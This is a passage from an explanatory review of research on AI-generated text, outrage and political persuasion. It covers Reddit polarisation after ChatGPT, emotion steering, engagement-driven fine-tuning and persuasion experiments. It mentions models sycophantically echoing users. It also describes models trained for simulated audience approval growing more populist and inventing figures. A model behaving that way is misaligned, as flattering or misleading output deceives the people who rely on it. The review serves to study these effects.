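That matches the gloomy but restrained text in the crisis audit fairly well. The match is only suggestive, because the internal measurements come from one Claude model and the crisis posts came from ChatGPT. The researchers stress that the patterns don't imply a model feels anything.

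### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Tests like these can't show what happens when people use chatbots to help write their own comments. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for effects of this use on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors, written in the six months around ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and in the same six months a year earlier.

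They compared the three months after the release with the three months before it, then subtracted the corresponding change from the year before, when ChatGPT did not exist. This design, known as difference-in-differences, is meant to remove seasonal patterns:

effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

The calculation compares authors with themselves, so a change in who was posting should not affect it much.

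The researchers measured ideology by counting phrases that one party used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for example, and "gas prices" as conservative. They gave each comment a slant score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), then classed commenters as liberal, neutral or conservative by the average slant of their comments between June and the start of December 2021.

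By this method, liberal authors' comments became 0.0030 more liberal after the release, and conservative authors' comments became 0.0026 more conservative. Wang and colleagues equate this with moving a median author into the most extreme 30% of their side. The shift is tiny, but it is enough to overtake many comments because most contain no partisan phrases and score about zero.

Civility improved slightly. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, a weakly significant drop (p < 0.1). The researchers compare this to moving a median comment to the 20th percentile, but the median comment scored only 0.003. Hostility, which they measured by how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", fell by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504. This drop was also small, but the statistical evidence for it was much stronger.

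Anger scores hardly changed. The researchers split liberal and conservative authors into active ones (the top 10% by number of comments) and inactive ones. The overall average anger score was 0.152. Scores fell by 0.0015 among active conservatives and did not change significantly in the other three groups.

Nobody recorded which comments involved AI, so the researchers inferred it from each comment's length, number of passive verbs, predictability under the older model GPT-2, and score from a detector built by OpenAI. They labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted. By their calculations, inactive authors showed the strongest signs of AI use after the release, and their slant moved about four times as much as active authors' did.

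Wang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that AI-assisted replies echo the post they answer. Replies with the AI label leaned towards the slant of the original post, whichever side it came from. This fits sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Echoing would moderate the slant of a reply to an opponent but strengthen that of a reply to an ally, and the researchers find the second effect is larger.

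#### Did ChatGPT cause the changes?

The rise in ideological polarisation is doubtful. The table separates the two years, using the estimates in the paper.

| Change in slant after 30 November | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Slant barely changed when ChatGPT came out. Nearly all of the effect comes from the year before, when both groups drifted towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the earlier pattern rather than an absolute divergence, but that pattern may be an artefact.

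The researchers sorted authors by what they wrote between June and the start of December 2021, which included the "before" months of the comparison year, September to November 2021. Someone who happened to use a few liberal phrases that autumn would count as a liberal author. Their later comments would probably look more moderate even if their views stayed the same, an effect called regression to the mean. Most of this drift would be over by the autumn of 2022. Subtracting the comparison year's drift from a flat trend a year later would create the appearance of polarisation.

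Regression to the mean should be strongest among people who comment rarely, because the researchers classify them based on only a few phrases. Inactive authors did show the largest shift.

Wang and colleagues also ran the analysis with false release dates. When they set the date a year early, both groups moved towards the centre by about 0.003. They take this as evidence that no polarising trend was already under way, though regression to the mean would produce the same result.

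The study's evidence of AI use is also weak. On average, the detector gave comments only a 28.6% probability of being human-written, although nine of the twelve months studied came before ChatGPT's release. The cut-off would also have labelled 30% of comments as AI-assisted even if nobody on Reddit had used AI. Among inactive authors, the signs of AI use again depend on the comparison year. Within 2022–23, the average length of their comments changed by less than 0.2 words after the release, and the detector rated the comments slightly more likely to be human-written.

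This also weakens the case for echoing. The slant measure counts phrases, so a reply that repeats "gas prices" while objecting to the argument still counts as conservative. Long, fluent replies may repeat more of a post's wording whether a person or a model writes them.

The sorting problem doesn't affect the fall in hostility, because the researchers did not group authors by tone. But the "before" months include the end of the national campaign for the US midterm elections of 8 November 2022, and the autumn of 2021 had no comparable campaign. People may have calmed down after the vote, and the tests with false dates covered only slant, not hostility or toxicity.

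Hostility also fell more among active authors, who showed the fewest signs of AI use, and it fell in comments that the detector classed as human. The end of the campaign is a simpler explanation than the one Wang and colleagues suggest, which is that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms.

The result most relevant to outrage is that anger did not rise. This is weak evidence about AI text itself, because few people may have been using ChatGPT to write Reddit comments in its first three months, and a large effect on a few comments would barely change the average. The study also covers only the earliest version of ChatGPT, so it can't show how current models affect a forum.

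### Asking for emotion

Asking a model for emotion does not necessarily produce anger. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the French company Mistral, most of them released in 2023 and 2024. They asked the models to change someone's mind on subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and illegal immigration. Some requests called for emotional arguments, some called for rational ones, and some did not specify the kind of argument. They used a word-counting program to measure what percentage of the words in each text expressed various emotions.

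The models used emotional language most when asked for it. It made up as much as 11% of all words in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's emotional texts. The emotional texts also had more words for anxiety and sadness than the rational texts, and in most models their overall tone was more positive than negative.

The rational texts, however, contained more anger words than the emotional ones, and in most models the plain request produced the most. When asked for an emotional appeal, these models seem to have appealed more to sympathy than to anger.

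However, the plain request left out the reader's gender and personality, which the other two requests included, so comparing the emotional texts with the rational ones is more reliable than comparing either with the plain ones. Word counts also miss blame expressed without angry words. A rational argument that explains which officials are at fault could anger readers more than an emotional one about grieving families.

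Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues asked models for emotion in general, not for anger. Asking for a particular emotion may not be enough to get it. In experiments on persuasion, models raised a text's emotional appeal 94% of the time, but the emotion did not match the intended one in 74% of cases.

### Training on partisan comments

An operator can also train a model on the kind of text they want. Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on comments and replies from 16 Reddit communities, many of them strongly partisan. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original, testing each with and without instructions about the discussion it was joining. Sixteen people then rated replies to ten comments, without knowing which replies came from a model.

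The fine-tuned model with instructions scored highest for credibility, at 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for real human replies. The original model with instructions wrote the most provocative replies, at 4.03. Training on partisan comments seems to have made the model sound more like a Reddit user, but not more inflammatory than instructions alone did. The instructions asked for engaging replies, which may have encouraged provocation.

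The original model may plausibly have written an exaggerated version of political argument, much as ChatGPT did in the crisis audit, and fine-tuning on real comments may have made its writing more ordinary. But the evidence is thin. With so few raters, the 0.16-point gap between the model and people could easily be chance, and the paper describes the model's training in two conflicting ways. The rating scale also treated "provocative" as a mixture of engaging and polarising, so it doesn't measure anger. The researchers report that the fine-tuned model tended to give increasingly extreme replies in polarised discussions, but they give no figures.

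### Changing emotion inside the model

Researchers can also change a text's emotion without mentioning it in the request, by strengthening an emotion vector while the model writes. This is called steering. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude this way, its text took on the corresponding emotion.

They also found that the vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current text, not a lasting mood. If the model writes a story about a furious character, the vectors represent that character's emotions, and may go back to representing the assistant's when the story ends. This helps explain how an assistant whose tone is usually even can write an enraged speech and then calmly answer a question about train times.

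Steering works in other models as well. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) used it to rewrite text in several languages and found it especially effective for sadness, anger and fear. Even in Hindi, where it worked least well, it shifted the measured emotion by about 50% on average. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Models of that size can run on an ordinary computer. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which people have with openly released models but not with commercial chatbots.

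These methods may capture the kind of emotion better than its intensity. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extracted emotion vectors from two open models, using stories by one model and then stories by the other. It checked how well the main patterns in the vectors lined up with arousal, which separates fury from mild irritation. The correlation reached 0.45 with one set of stories but never exceeded 0.17 with the other. An apparent difference in how strongly two models represent anger could therefore come partly from the stories used to measure it.

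## Experiments that select text for audience approval

A language model with an even default tone can still come to write angry text that nobody asked for. This can happen when an audience prefers angry drafts slightly more often and an operator keeps the preferred drafts or trains the model on them. Operators who follow their view counts do this slowly by hand. Researchers have run faster versions with simulated voters, newspaper articles and, in advertising, real Facebook users.

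### How selection raises outrage

Suppose a model writes *n* drafts of a post about a rise in bus fares, and the correlation between how engaging and how outraged the drafts are is fairly weak, at 0.3. On average, the most engaging draft will be 0.3 × *m*ₙ standard deviations more outraged than a typical draft. Here *m*ₙ is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

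| Number of drafts | Engagement of the winner | Outrage of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.56 | +0.17 |
| 10 | +1.54 | +0.46 |
| 100 | +2.51 | +0.75 |

Both columns give averages in standard deviations above a typical draft. A draft at +0.46 is angrier than about 68% of drafts, and one at +0.75 is angrier than about 77%. Generating more drafts has a diminishing effect, and even 10,000 would raise outrage only to about +1.16.

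The calculation assumes that engagement scores follow a normal distribution, that the drafts are independent, and that average outrage rises in a straight line with engagement. Selecting drafts for engagement would raise outrage even if nobody wanted or measured it. If the audience disliked anger and the correlation were −0.3, the same selection would make the text calmer by the same amounts.

Training a model on the winning drafts lets selection reach the same result with fewer drafts. Real models imitate imperfectly, but if one learned to imitate the winners from sets of ten drafts perfectly, each new draft would be as engaging, on average, as the best of ten old ones. Picking the best of ten new drafts would then be equivalent to picking the best of a hundred old ones, so outrage would reach +0.75 after two rounds of ten.

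Real correlations may be weaker than 0.3, and their direction depends on what the operator counts. Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, trained models on about 2.3 million posts from X, Bluesky and Mastodon to predict engagement from wording alone, after adjusting for follower counts and time of posting. For X posts without links, predicted shares correlated at 0.11 to 0.12 with insults, attacks on identity and toxicity, and at −0.21 with respect. At a correlation of 0.12, the top-scoring draft of 100 would be only 0.30 standard deviations more toxic than average. The correlation with actual shares is probably weaker still, because the predictions correlated with them at only 0.24.

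Other kinds of engagement favoured different writing. Personal stories and warmth attracted likes on all three platforms, and reasoning and compassion attracted shares on Mastodon. An operator who selected for likes might therefore get sentimental posts instead of furious ones. The posts covered every subject, so political posts may follow a different pattern.

The straight-line assumption also fails for extreme language. On X, predicted likes rose with toxicity up to a score of about 0.14 out of 1, then fell. The 1% of posts with the highest predicted engagement were less toxic than the typical post. Heavy selection for engagement may therefore produce text that is much less toxic than the most abusive posts.

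An operator can also skip the audience and ask an LLM judge which draft is the most engaging. *Polarization by Default* (2026) tested language models as curators of social media posts. Models told to pick engaging posts chose ones that were more toxic than the pool they chose from, while models told to pick informative posts chose less toxic ones. Asking a model for the most engaging draft can therefore select for hostility, even if the operator doesn't intend it.

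### Training models on simulated voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for approval changes what models write. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on the choices of simulated audiences.

In the election task, a model read the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and wrote a one-paragraph campaign speech. In the social media task, it read a news article and wrote a post designed to get likes. In the sales task, it worked from descriptions of electronic products. The instructions for all three tasks required the model to stay faithful to its source.

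Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts about them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways:

- **Rejection fine-tuning** keeps the message that most of the audience preferred and discards the other. The model then learns to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand.
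- **Text feedback** does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages. This gives it information about why a message won.

For each task, the researchers used 1,024 biographies, articles or products for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the tests, each trained model competed against its untrained version, so a win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference. GPT-4o then checked the messages for populist language and for what El and Zou call disinformation. The table shows the results for politics and social media, with gains in percentage points above 50%.

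| Model | Vote gain | Populist speeches | Speeches with disinformation | Engagement gain | Posts with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.69% | 5.70% | – | 1.66% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | 30.01% | 6.97% | 5.44 | 3.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 3.04 | 29.87% | 7.23% | 7.51 | 4.79% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.02% | 5.08% | – | 7.78% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.16 | 24.45% | 6.41% | 2.82 | 6.64% |
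| Llama, text feedback | 4.87 | 24.97% | 6.41% | 2.43 | 5.53% |

Both models won more votes after training, and both wrote populist speeches more often. With rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's speeches that were populist rose by 3.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 12.5%. The toy example would predict a rise of about this size if populism and approval were weakly linked. If populism is a matter of degree and the judge flags speeches above a fixed level, the average populism of Qwen's speeches rose by about 0.1 standard deviations. Choosing the better of two drafts would produce that rise if the correlation between populism and approval were about 0.17.

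Some of the relative increases sound alarming because the starting rates were low. Training with text feedback raised the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The same training raised the share encouraging unsafe or illegal behaviour by 16.3%, from 1.60% to 1.86%, or about three more posts in 1,024.

Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 14.7% with rejection fine-tuning and by 28.9% with text feedback, even though the posts became more popular with the simulated audience. Posts can evidently gain approval without containing more disinformation, and selecting for approval can have different side effects in different models, even with the same task and audience.

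El and Zou's abstract makes the election result look more dramatic than it was by combining figures from two models. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, but both harm figures came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.41 points. Llama trained with text feedback produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. The abstract El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still combines the two models' results.

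#### What the judge counted

El and Zou asked the judge whether a speech used charged populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken." Such language overlaps with outrage but is not the same, because a promise to fight for the people can be hopeful, and an article can accuse an official of theft without using a populist slogan.

The example they print comes closer to outrage. A speech written before training called the candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while one written after training had the candidate standing against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The trained model added a culprit, the change that produced most of the anger in Rebasso's Dutch experiments. However, nobody measured how readers felt about these speeches.

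"Disinformation" meant any number or statistic that did not appear in the source. One post about a bombing gave 80 deaths where the source article had reported at least 78. This definition would include a true figure that the model had learned in training but exclude a false accusation that contained no number.

#### How far to trust the result

The simulated audience is the biggest weakness. Its 20 characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, so it does not represent any electorate well. El and Zou acknowledge that a model playing an audience may favor text because it matches the model's own style, and that real people could draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented facts.

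A repeat of the experiments used an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism rose again, by 14% to 25% depending on the model and training method, but disinformation in speeches did not rise on average. These voters had no party, so the test could not show whether attacking progressives would lose a candidate their votes.

Populism rose in all eight comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The size of each increase is less certain. Two separate samples of 1,024 speeches could easily differ by up to 3.9 percentage points by chance, which is more than the 3.3-point increase for Qwen. The true margin is probably narrower because the trained and untrained models wrote about the same candidates. The paper's standard deviations do not measure this uncertainty, since they come from running the judge three times and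 mainly reflect the judge's consistency.

People checked the judge's labels on only 20 messages for each type of harm. For populism, they disagreed with the judge on two of the 20. That is reasonable agreement, but the sample is too small to rule out errors of a few percentage points. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen drafts, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from further training of any kind.

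Real people judged only the sales pitches. Thirty-eight participants compared descriptions of 49 products written by the untrained Llama and by Llama trained with text feedback, and they chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest. It still indicates that approval from a simulated audience can carry over to real people for sales pitches, though voters choosing a candidate may behave differently.

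The models were also small even when the study came out. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI's system rejected the election job. On social media posts, GPT-4o mini gained 1.66 points from rejection fine-tuning and lost a point with text feedback. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the election experiment, with stronger models or with real voters.

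### Feedback from real audiences

Advertising provides the best evidence that this kind of training works on real audiences. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta model called AdLlama to write ads that people click on. They first trained a scoring model on past ads that differed only in their text, to predict which version had the higher click rate. AdLlama then wrote new ads and learned from the scores they received to write ads that scored higher.

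In a ten-week test in 2024, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, so AdLlama increased clicks even with a person approving each ad.

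Jiang and colleagues did not report whether the ads became angrier or less honest. They did find that the model tended to write ads that were too long, so they added a penalty for length. Length was easy to notice and measure, but a company that trained a model on political posts could penalise outrage only if it thought to measure it.

Simulated audiences are a weaker guide to what people click on. *LOLA* (2024) tested whether language models could identify which headlines had won in real tests on readers, and even the best fine-tuned models were often wrong. Selection favours whatever the scorer rates highly, so if the scorer imitates the public poorly, an operator may end up with angrier text and few extra readers.

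Törnberg had GPT-5 mini rewrite nine neutral sentences in eight styles, including angry, populist, positive and informational. For each platform, a scoring model based on real engagement then picked the version with the highest predicted engagement. When the rewrites had to stay very close to the original meaning, the predicted gains were small. Looser limits made the predicted gains four to six times as large, and the selected versions contained more moral-emotional language and incivility.

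The winning Mastodon version of a sentence about a housing plan called it "infuriating that our homes and futures are being bargained over". Sharing on Mastodon favours reasoning, but the scoring model in this test combined shares with likes, which favour emotional intensity there. Törnberg had requested angry and populist versions, so the test shows which styles win but not whether anger appears unrequested. The test used nine sentences, too few to estimate how often anger would win, and no live audience saw the rewrites.

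Angry text doesn't always get the most approval. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), researchers trained one model on comments with many likes and another on random comments. The first model's comments had about three times the predicted engagement of the second's. But comments by a model trained on extreme climate denial scored lower (2.37) than those by a model trained on comments from people who accept climate change (3.23).

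*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network populated by AI agents. Among the accounts that posted toxic content, 80% received slightly more engagement on their other posts, while the other 20% received far more on their toxic ones. An AI audience is weak evidence about people, but the split suggests that averages could mislead. Someone who runs many accounts and keeps only the most successful could end up with toxic ones even if toxic posts usually get less engagement.

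### Making news articles more engaging

Newspapers have a commercial reason to ask for engaging text. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) studied what happens when they do. The researchers had GPT-4o mini score 13,508 widely shared *New York Times* articles from January 2019 to May 2021 for how engaging and how polarising each was, on a scale of 1 to 10.

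The more engaging articles also tended to be more polarising, with a correlation of about 0.38, slightly higher than in the toy example. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for topic, so it was not only because some topics, such as politics, are both more engaging and more divisive than others. The same model gave both scores, which may have inflated the correlation, but human ratings also showed a positive relationship.

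Without mentioning politics, the researchers then asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite each article to be more engaging. The median polarisation score rose from 6 to 7. The mean rose less, from 5.53 to 5.89, or about 0.15 standard deviations. Articles that gained more engagement generally gained more polarisation. Asking for less engaging versions had a much larger effect, lowering the mean to 3.09.

GPT-4o mini both wrote and scored these rewrites, and models tend to give their own writing higher scores. On about 1,000 of the original articles, its scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.72 for polarisation and 0.65 for engagement, which is good agreement for such subjective qualities. However, "engagement" means a judge's opinion of how well an article would hold attention, as nobody measured clicks or reading time.

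Polarisation in this study means how politically divisive an article is, which in the *New York Times* mostly meant how far it leaned left. An article can be slanted while staying calm in tone, through choices about whom to quote and what to leave out. A furious article about a bank's hidden fees might anger readers of every party without favouring any of them. The study therefore shows that asking for engagement can push text towards one side, but it is only indirect evidence about outrage.

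The wording of the rewrites is more direct evidence. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 purely for engagement and had it rewrite an article about the shortage of coronavirus tests in the US Senate. The rewrite opened with a "startling revelation" and a "chilling message", and questioned the integrity of President Trump's claim that anyone could get a test. It also turned the reporter's paraphrase of a historian's criticism of Trump into a direct quotation, which a newspaper could hardly print, although Cheng and colleagues report that their checks ruled out fabrication as a general concern.

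### Training for two goals

To limit the slant, Cheng and colleagues trained another version of Llama 3 to make articles engaging and to avoid polarisation at the same time. They first taught a model to tell the less polarising of two versions of an article from the more polarising one. They then trained the writing model on pairs of more and less engaging versions, with an adjustment for how polarising each version was. In simplified form, the model learned to maximise

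(1 − *w*) × engagement − *w* × polarisation

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the publisher chooses. As in ordinary preference training, a further term keeps the model close to its starting point.

In a hypothetical example, an angrier-sounding draft scores 9 for engagement and 8 for polarisation, while a milder draft scores 8 and 5. Training only for engagement favours the angrier draft. If polarisation is subtracted from engagement and each has a weight of 0.5, the angrier draft scores 0.5 and the milder one 1.5. The milder draft has one point less engagement but three points less polarisation, so it scores higher whenever the weight on polarisation, *w*, is above 0.25.

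The researchers used equal weights in their main test. A different model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared the rewrites of 983 articles with the originals.

| Training goal | Change in engagement | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| Engagement and low polarisation | +2.13 | +0.80 |

The two-goal model kept 83% of the gain in engagement and avoided a little over half of the added polarisation, though its articles were still more slanted than the originals. Human raters and another language model gave broadly similar results. The two-goal model seems to have limited polarisation by using less provocative language and more balanced perspectives, while keeping the strong openings and clear storytelling that make articles engaging.

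The two-goal version of the coronavirus article was still dramatic, with a "stark divide" and senators "left in the dark", but it focused less on Trump's character and more on unequal access. Gemini scored it 8 for engagement, the same as the engagement-only version, and 6 for polarisation, the same as the original.

#### What the remedy costs

In the main test, restraint reduced polarisation by 0.95 points and engagement by only 0.44. Further restraint reduced engagement more for each point of polarisation avoided. Cheng and colleagues trained nine models with values of *w* from 0.1 to 0.9. Across that range, polarisation fell by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1, a loss of nearly two points of engagement for each point of polarisation avoided.

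The result was different when both goals were added to a model already trained to write less polarising articles. Its rewrites were 0.78 points less polarising than the originals and about equally engaging. At least by this measure, a publisher can therefore make articles less polarising without losing readers' interest, but it gives up the increase in engagement that was the reason for using the model.

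In practice, the publisher also needs an open model, thousands of articles with alternative versions, and someone who can train and test the result. Asking ChatGPT to pursue both goals is easier, but Cheng and colleagues found that it worked less well. The publisher has to decide in advance what to penalise, because a model trained to avoid partisan slant could still learn to make readers furious at banks, landlords or a missing child's parents.

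Headline writers face a similar problem with clickbait. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a system in which one scoring model steers the text toward engaging headlines as it is written, while another steers it away from exaggeration. In slides titled *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) proposes teaching models why some headlines do better in tests on readers, not just which ones do. Both approaches depend on the people using them wanting to avoid clickbait.

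Many newspapers have reasons to hold back. Cheng and colleagues list the political views of owners and journalists, readers' preferences and the value of a reputation for trustworthy reporting. These are reasons to be consistent, but not necessarily neutral. A partisan newspaper might want to keep or increase its slant. The researchers also trained a version that favoured left-leaning perspectives.

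An anonymous channel that depends on advertising has much less to lose. The ghost creators Tani traced had no newspaper's name to protect, and a channel that loses its audience's trust can reappear under another name. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the harm from disinformation, while the company that spreads it keeps the revenue. Such a business may be unwilling to give up even 0.44 points of engagement.

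## Experiments on whether emotional AI text persuades

An advertising business needs only views, but a political campaign or an influence operation usually wants to change opinions as well. Successful political writing tends to be emotional, but it may also have better evidence or a more popular cause, so its success doesn't confirm the common assumption that emotion makes AI text persuasive. To find out what emotion contributes, researchers have kept a text's content the same while changing its emotion. They have also told language models to persuade people in different ways and compared the results.

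### Changing only the emotion

The most direct test of anger is *Dissecting the persuasiveness of AI writing in climate change articles*, a preregistered experiment with 1,746 people in the United States. Human writers and GPT-4 wrote versions of articles with the same titles and content, each framed around hope, threat, sadness or anger. GPT-4's versions were at least as persuasive as the human ones. The researchers found no evidence that the frame affected how persuasive an article was, or that GPT-4 did better with some frames than with others. Articles that readers rated as more convincing and more novel persuaded more, but readers who have just changed their minds may be more likely to call an article convincing.

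The experiment could still have missed a small advantage for anger. If participants were split evenly, about 436 people read each frame. A simple comparison of two groups that size has a margin of error of about ±0.13 standard deviations and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.19, though adjusting for people's earlier views would improve on this. In Rebasso's Dutch experiments, blaming a culprit raised anger by only 0.08 to 0.20 standard deviations, and any resulting change in opinion would probably be smaller. All four frames were also emotional, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an angry article compares with a plain one.

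Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, compared emotional arguments with plainer ones. They collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but only one was emotional. They then used GPT-4o to tone down the emotional argument and add emotion to the plain one. Raters compared 50 of these rewrites with the originals and gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for similarity of content.

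Other people judged which argument was more convincing, first in the original pair and then in pairs where GPT-4o had rewritten one or both arguments. If someone preferred the emotional argument at first but found the two equally convincing after GPT-4o toned down the emotion, the emotion had made that argument more convincing. The researchers avoided showing two versions of one argument side by side, because people might answer based on whether they think emotion should matter.

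Changing the emotion made no difference to the judgement in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. In debates from the British and German parliaments, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points on average. In arguments from an online portal, it helped in about 18% of cases and hurt in about 18%. In a German collection on health, law, finance and politics, it helped in only 14% of cases and hurt in 30%, perhaps because arguments on those topics need factual evidence.

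Some of these changes must be noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice. Noise should push judgements in both directions about equally, so the difference between how often emotion helped and how often it hurt is a better measure of its effect than the share of judgements that changed. By that measure, emotion modestly helped parliamentary arguments, had no average effect on the portal's arguments and weakened those in the German collection.

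Chen and Eger did not separate anger from other emotions. Earlier research on German arguments, which they review, found that joy and pride made arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. Chen and Eger also measured convincingness rather than opinions, and a reader can call an argument convincing without changing their mind.

### Emotional wording and faulty arguments

Emotion might also make a bad argument more persuasive by distracting readers from its faults. Chen, Greschner and colleagues tested this with fallacies, such as the claim that ferrets must be wonderful pets because more people are keeping them.

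The researchers first checked whether language models could make faulty arguments more emotional without changing the reasoning. Eight models rewrote arguments to evoke one of six emotions, using personal stories, mental pictures, vivid descriptions or loaded words. People who rated 200 of the rewrites found that the models had preserved the faulty reasoning in 89% of cases and raised the emotional appeal in 94%, but missed the intended emotion in 74%. The sample included only 25 texts per model, and the raters often disagreed about emotion. The models also received only one basic prompt, so better instructions might give better results.

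For the second stage, the researchers kept the four most suitable models and dropped vivid descriptions, which had often altered the reasoning. Three crowdworkers judged each of 200 original arguments and 800 emotional rewrites. They named the type of fallacy, chose the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

Readers were worse at naming the fallacy in the rewrites. Their F1 score, averaged across fallacy types, fell from 0.563 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. The share of arguments in which they saw any fallacy fell less, from about 91% to 86%. Emotional wording therefore seems to have made it harder for readers to identify what was wrong with an argument, though they usually still noticed a problem.

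Loaded words lowered accuracy the most for three of the four models. This may be because they are scattered through the argument, while a story or a mental picture usually adds a sentence without changing the original wording. Part of the drop may be unrelated to emotion. If a rewrite accidentally changed the reasoning, a reader who correctly described the new version would count as wrong.

Readers rated the emotional rewrites only slightly more convincing than the originals, by 0.04 standard deviations on average. There was plenty of room for a larger increase, since readers gave 59% of all arguments the lowest possible rating. Readers tended to find an argument more convincing when they missed a fallacy in it, but the emotional wording did not hide enough fallacies to change the ratings much overall.

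Readers who felt fear, sadness or enjoyment rated arguments as more convincing, about 0.3 standard deviations above average. Those who felt anger or disgust found arguments less convincing than readers who felt nothing. Angry readers were no worse at naming fallacies than readers who felt no emotion (F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.44). These results don't show that anger protects people from bad arguments, because the readers reported their own emotions and a bad argument may have made them angry at whoever wrote it. The arguments also came from teaching materials on logic, where the faults are easier to spot than in a typical political post.

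### Facts and feelings in conversation

The largest persuasion experiments have tested whole strategies instead of single emotions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models talked with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

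The models received one of eight instructions at random. One asked for facts and evidence, and three others asked for storytelling, appeals to what other people think, and techniques from parliamentary debates. Two more asked for moral reframing, which links a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. Of the last two, one let the model choose among these strategies, and the other told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

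The simple instruction moved opinions by 8.34 points and the information instruction by 10.60. The next-best instruction beat the simple one by only 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the simple one. Instructions that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.76, but only eight instructions were compared and the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

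Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar result. The researchers trained a scoring model on past conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and added about one factual claim per conversation. The selection seems to have favored more informative replies, though nobody measured whether the chosen replies were also angrier.

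The additional claims were often wrong. When told to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. A large Llama model told to make information up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

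*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that the amount of information matters. AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models' replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. This suggests that the AI's advantage came more from information than from emotional skill, although a short reply also leaves less room for a moving story.

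This does not rule out a role for anger, because Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did not tell any model to make people angry, and they did not measure how the facts made people feel. A list of payments from a building company to a minister's relatives, for example, is informative and could also make readers furious.

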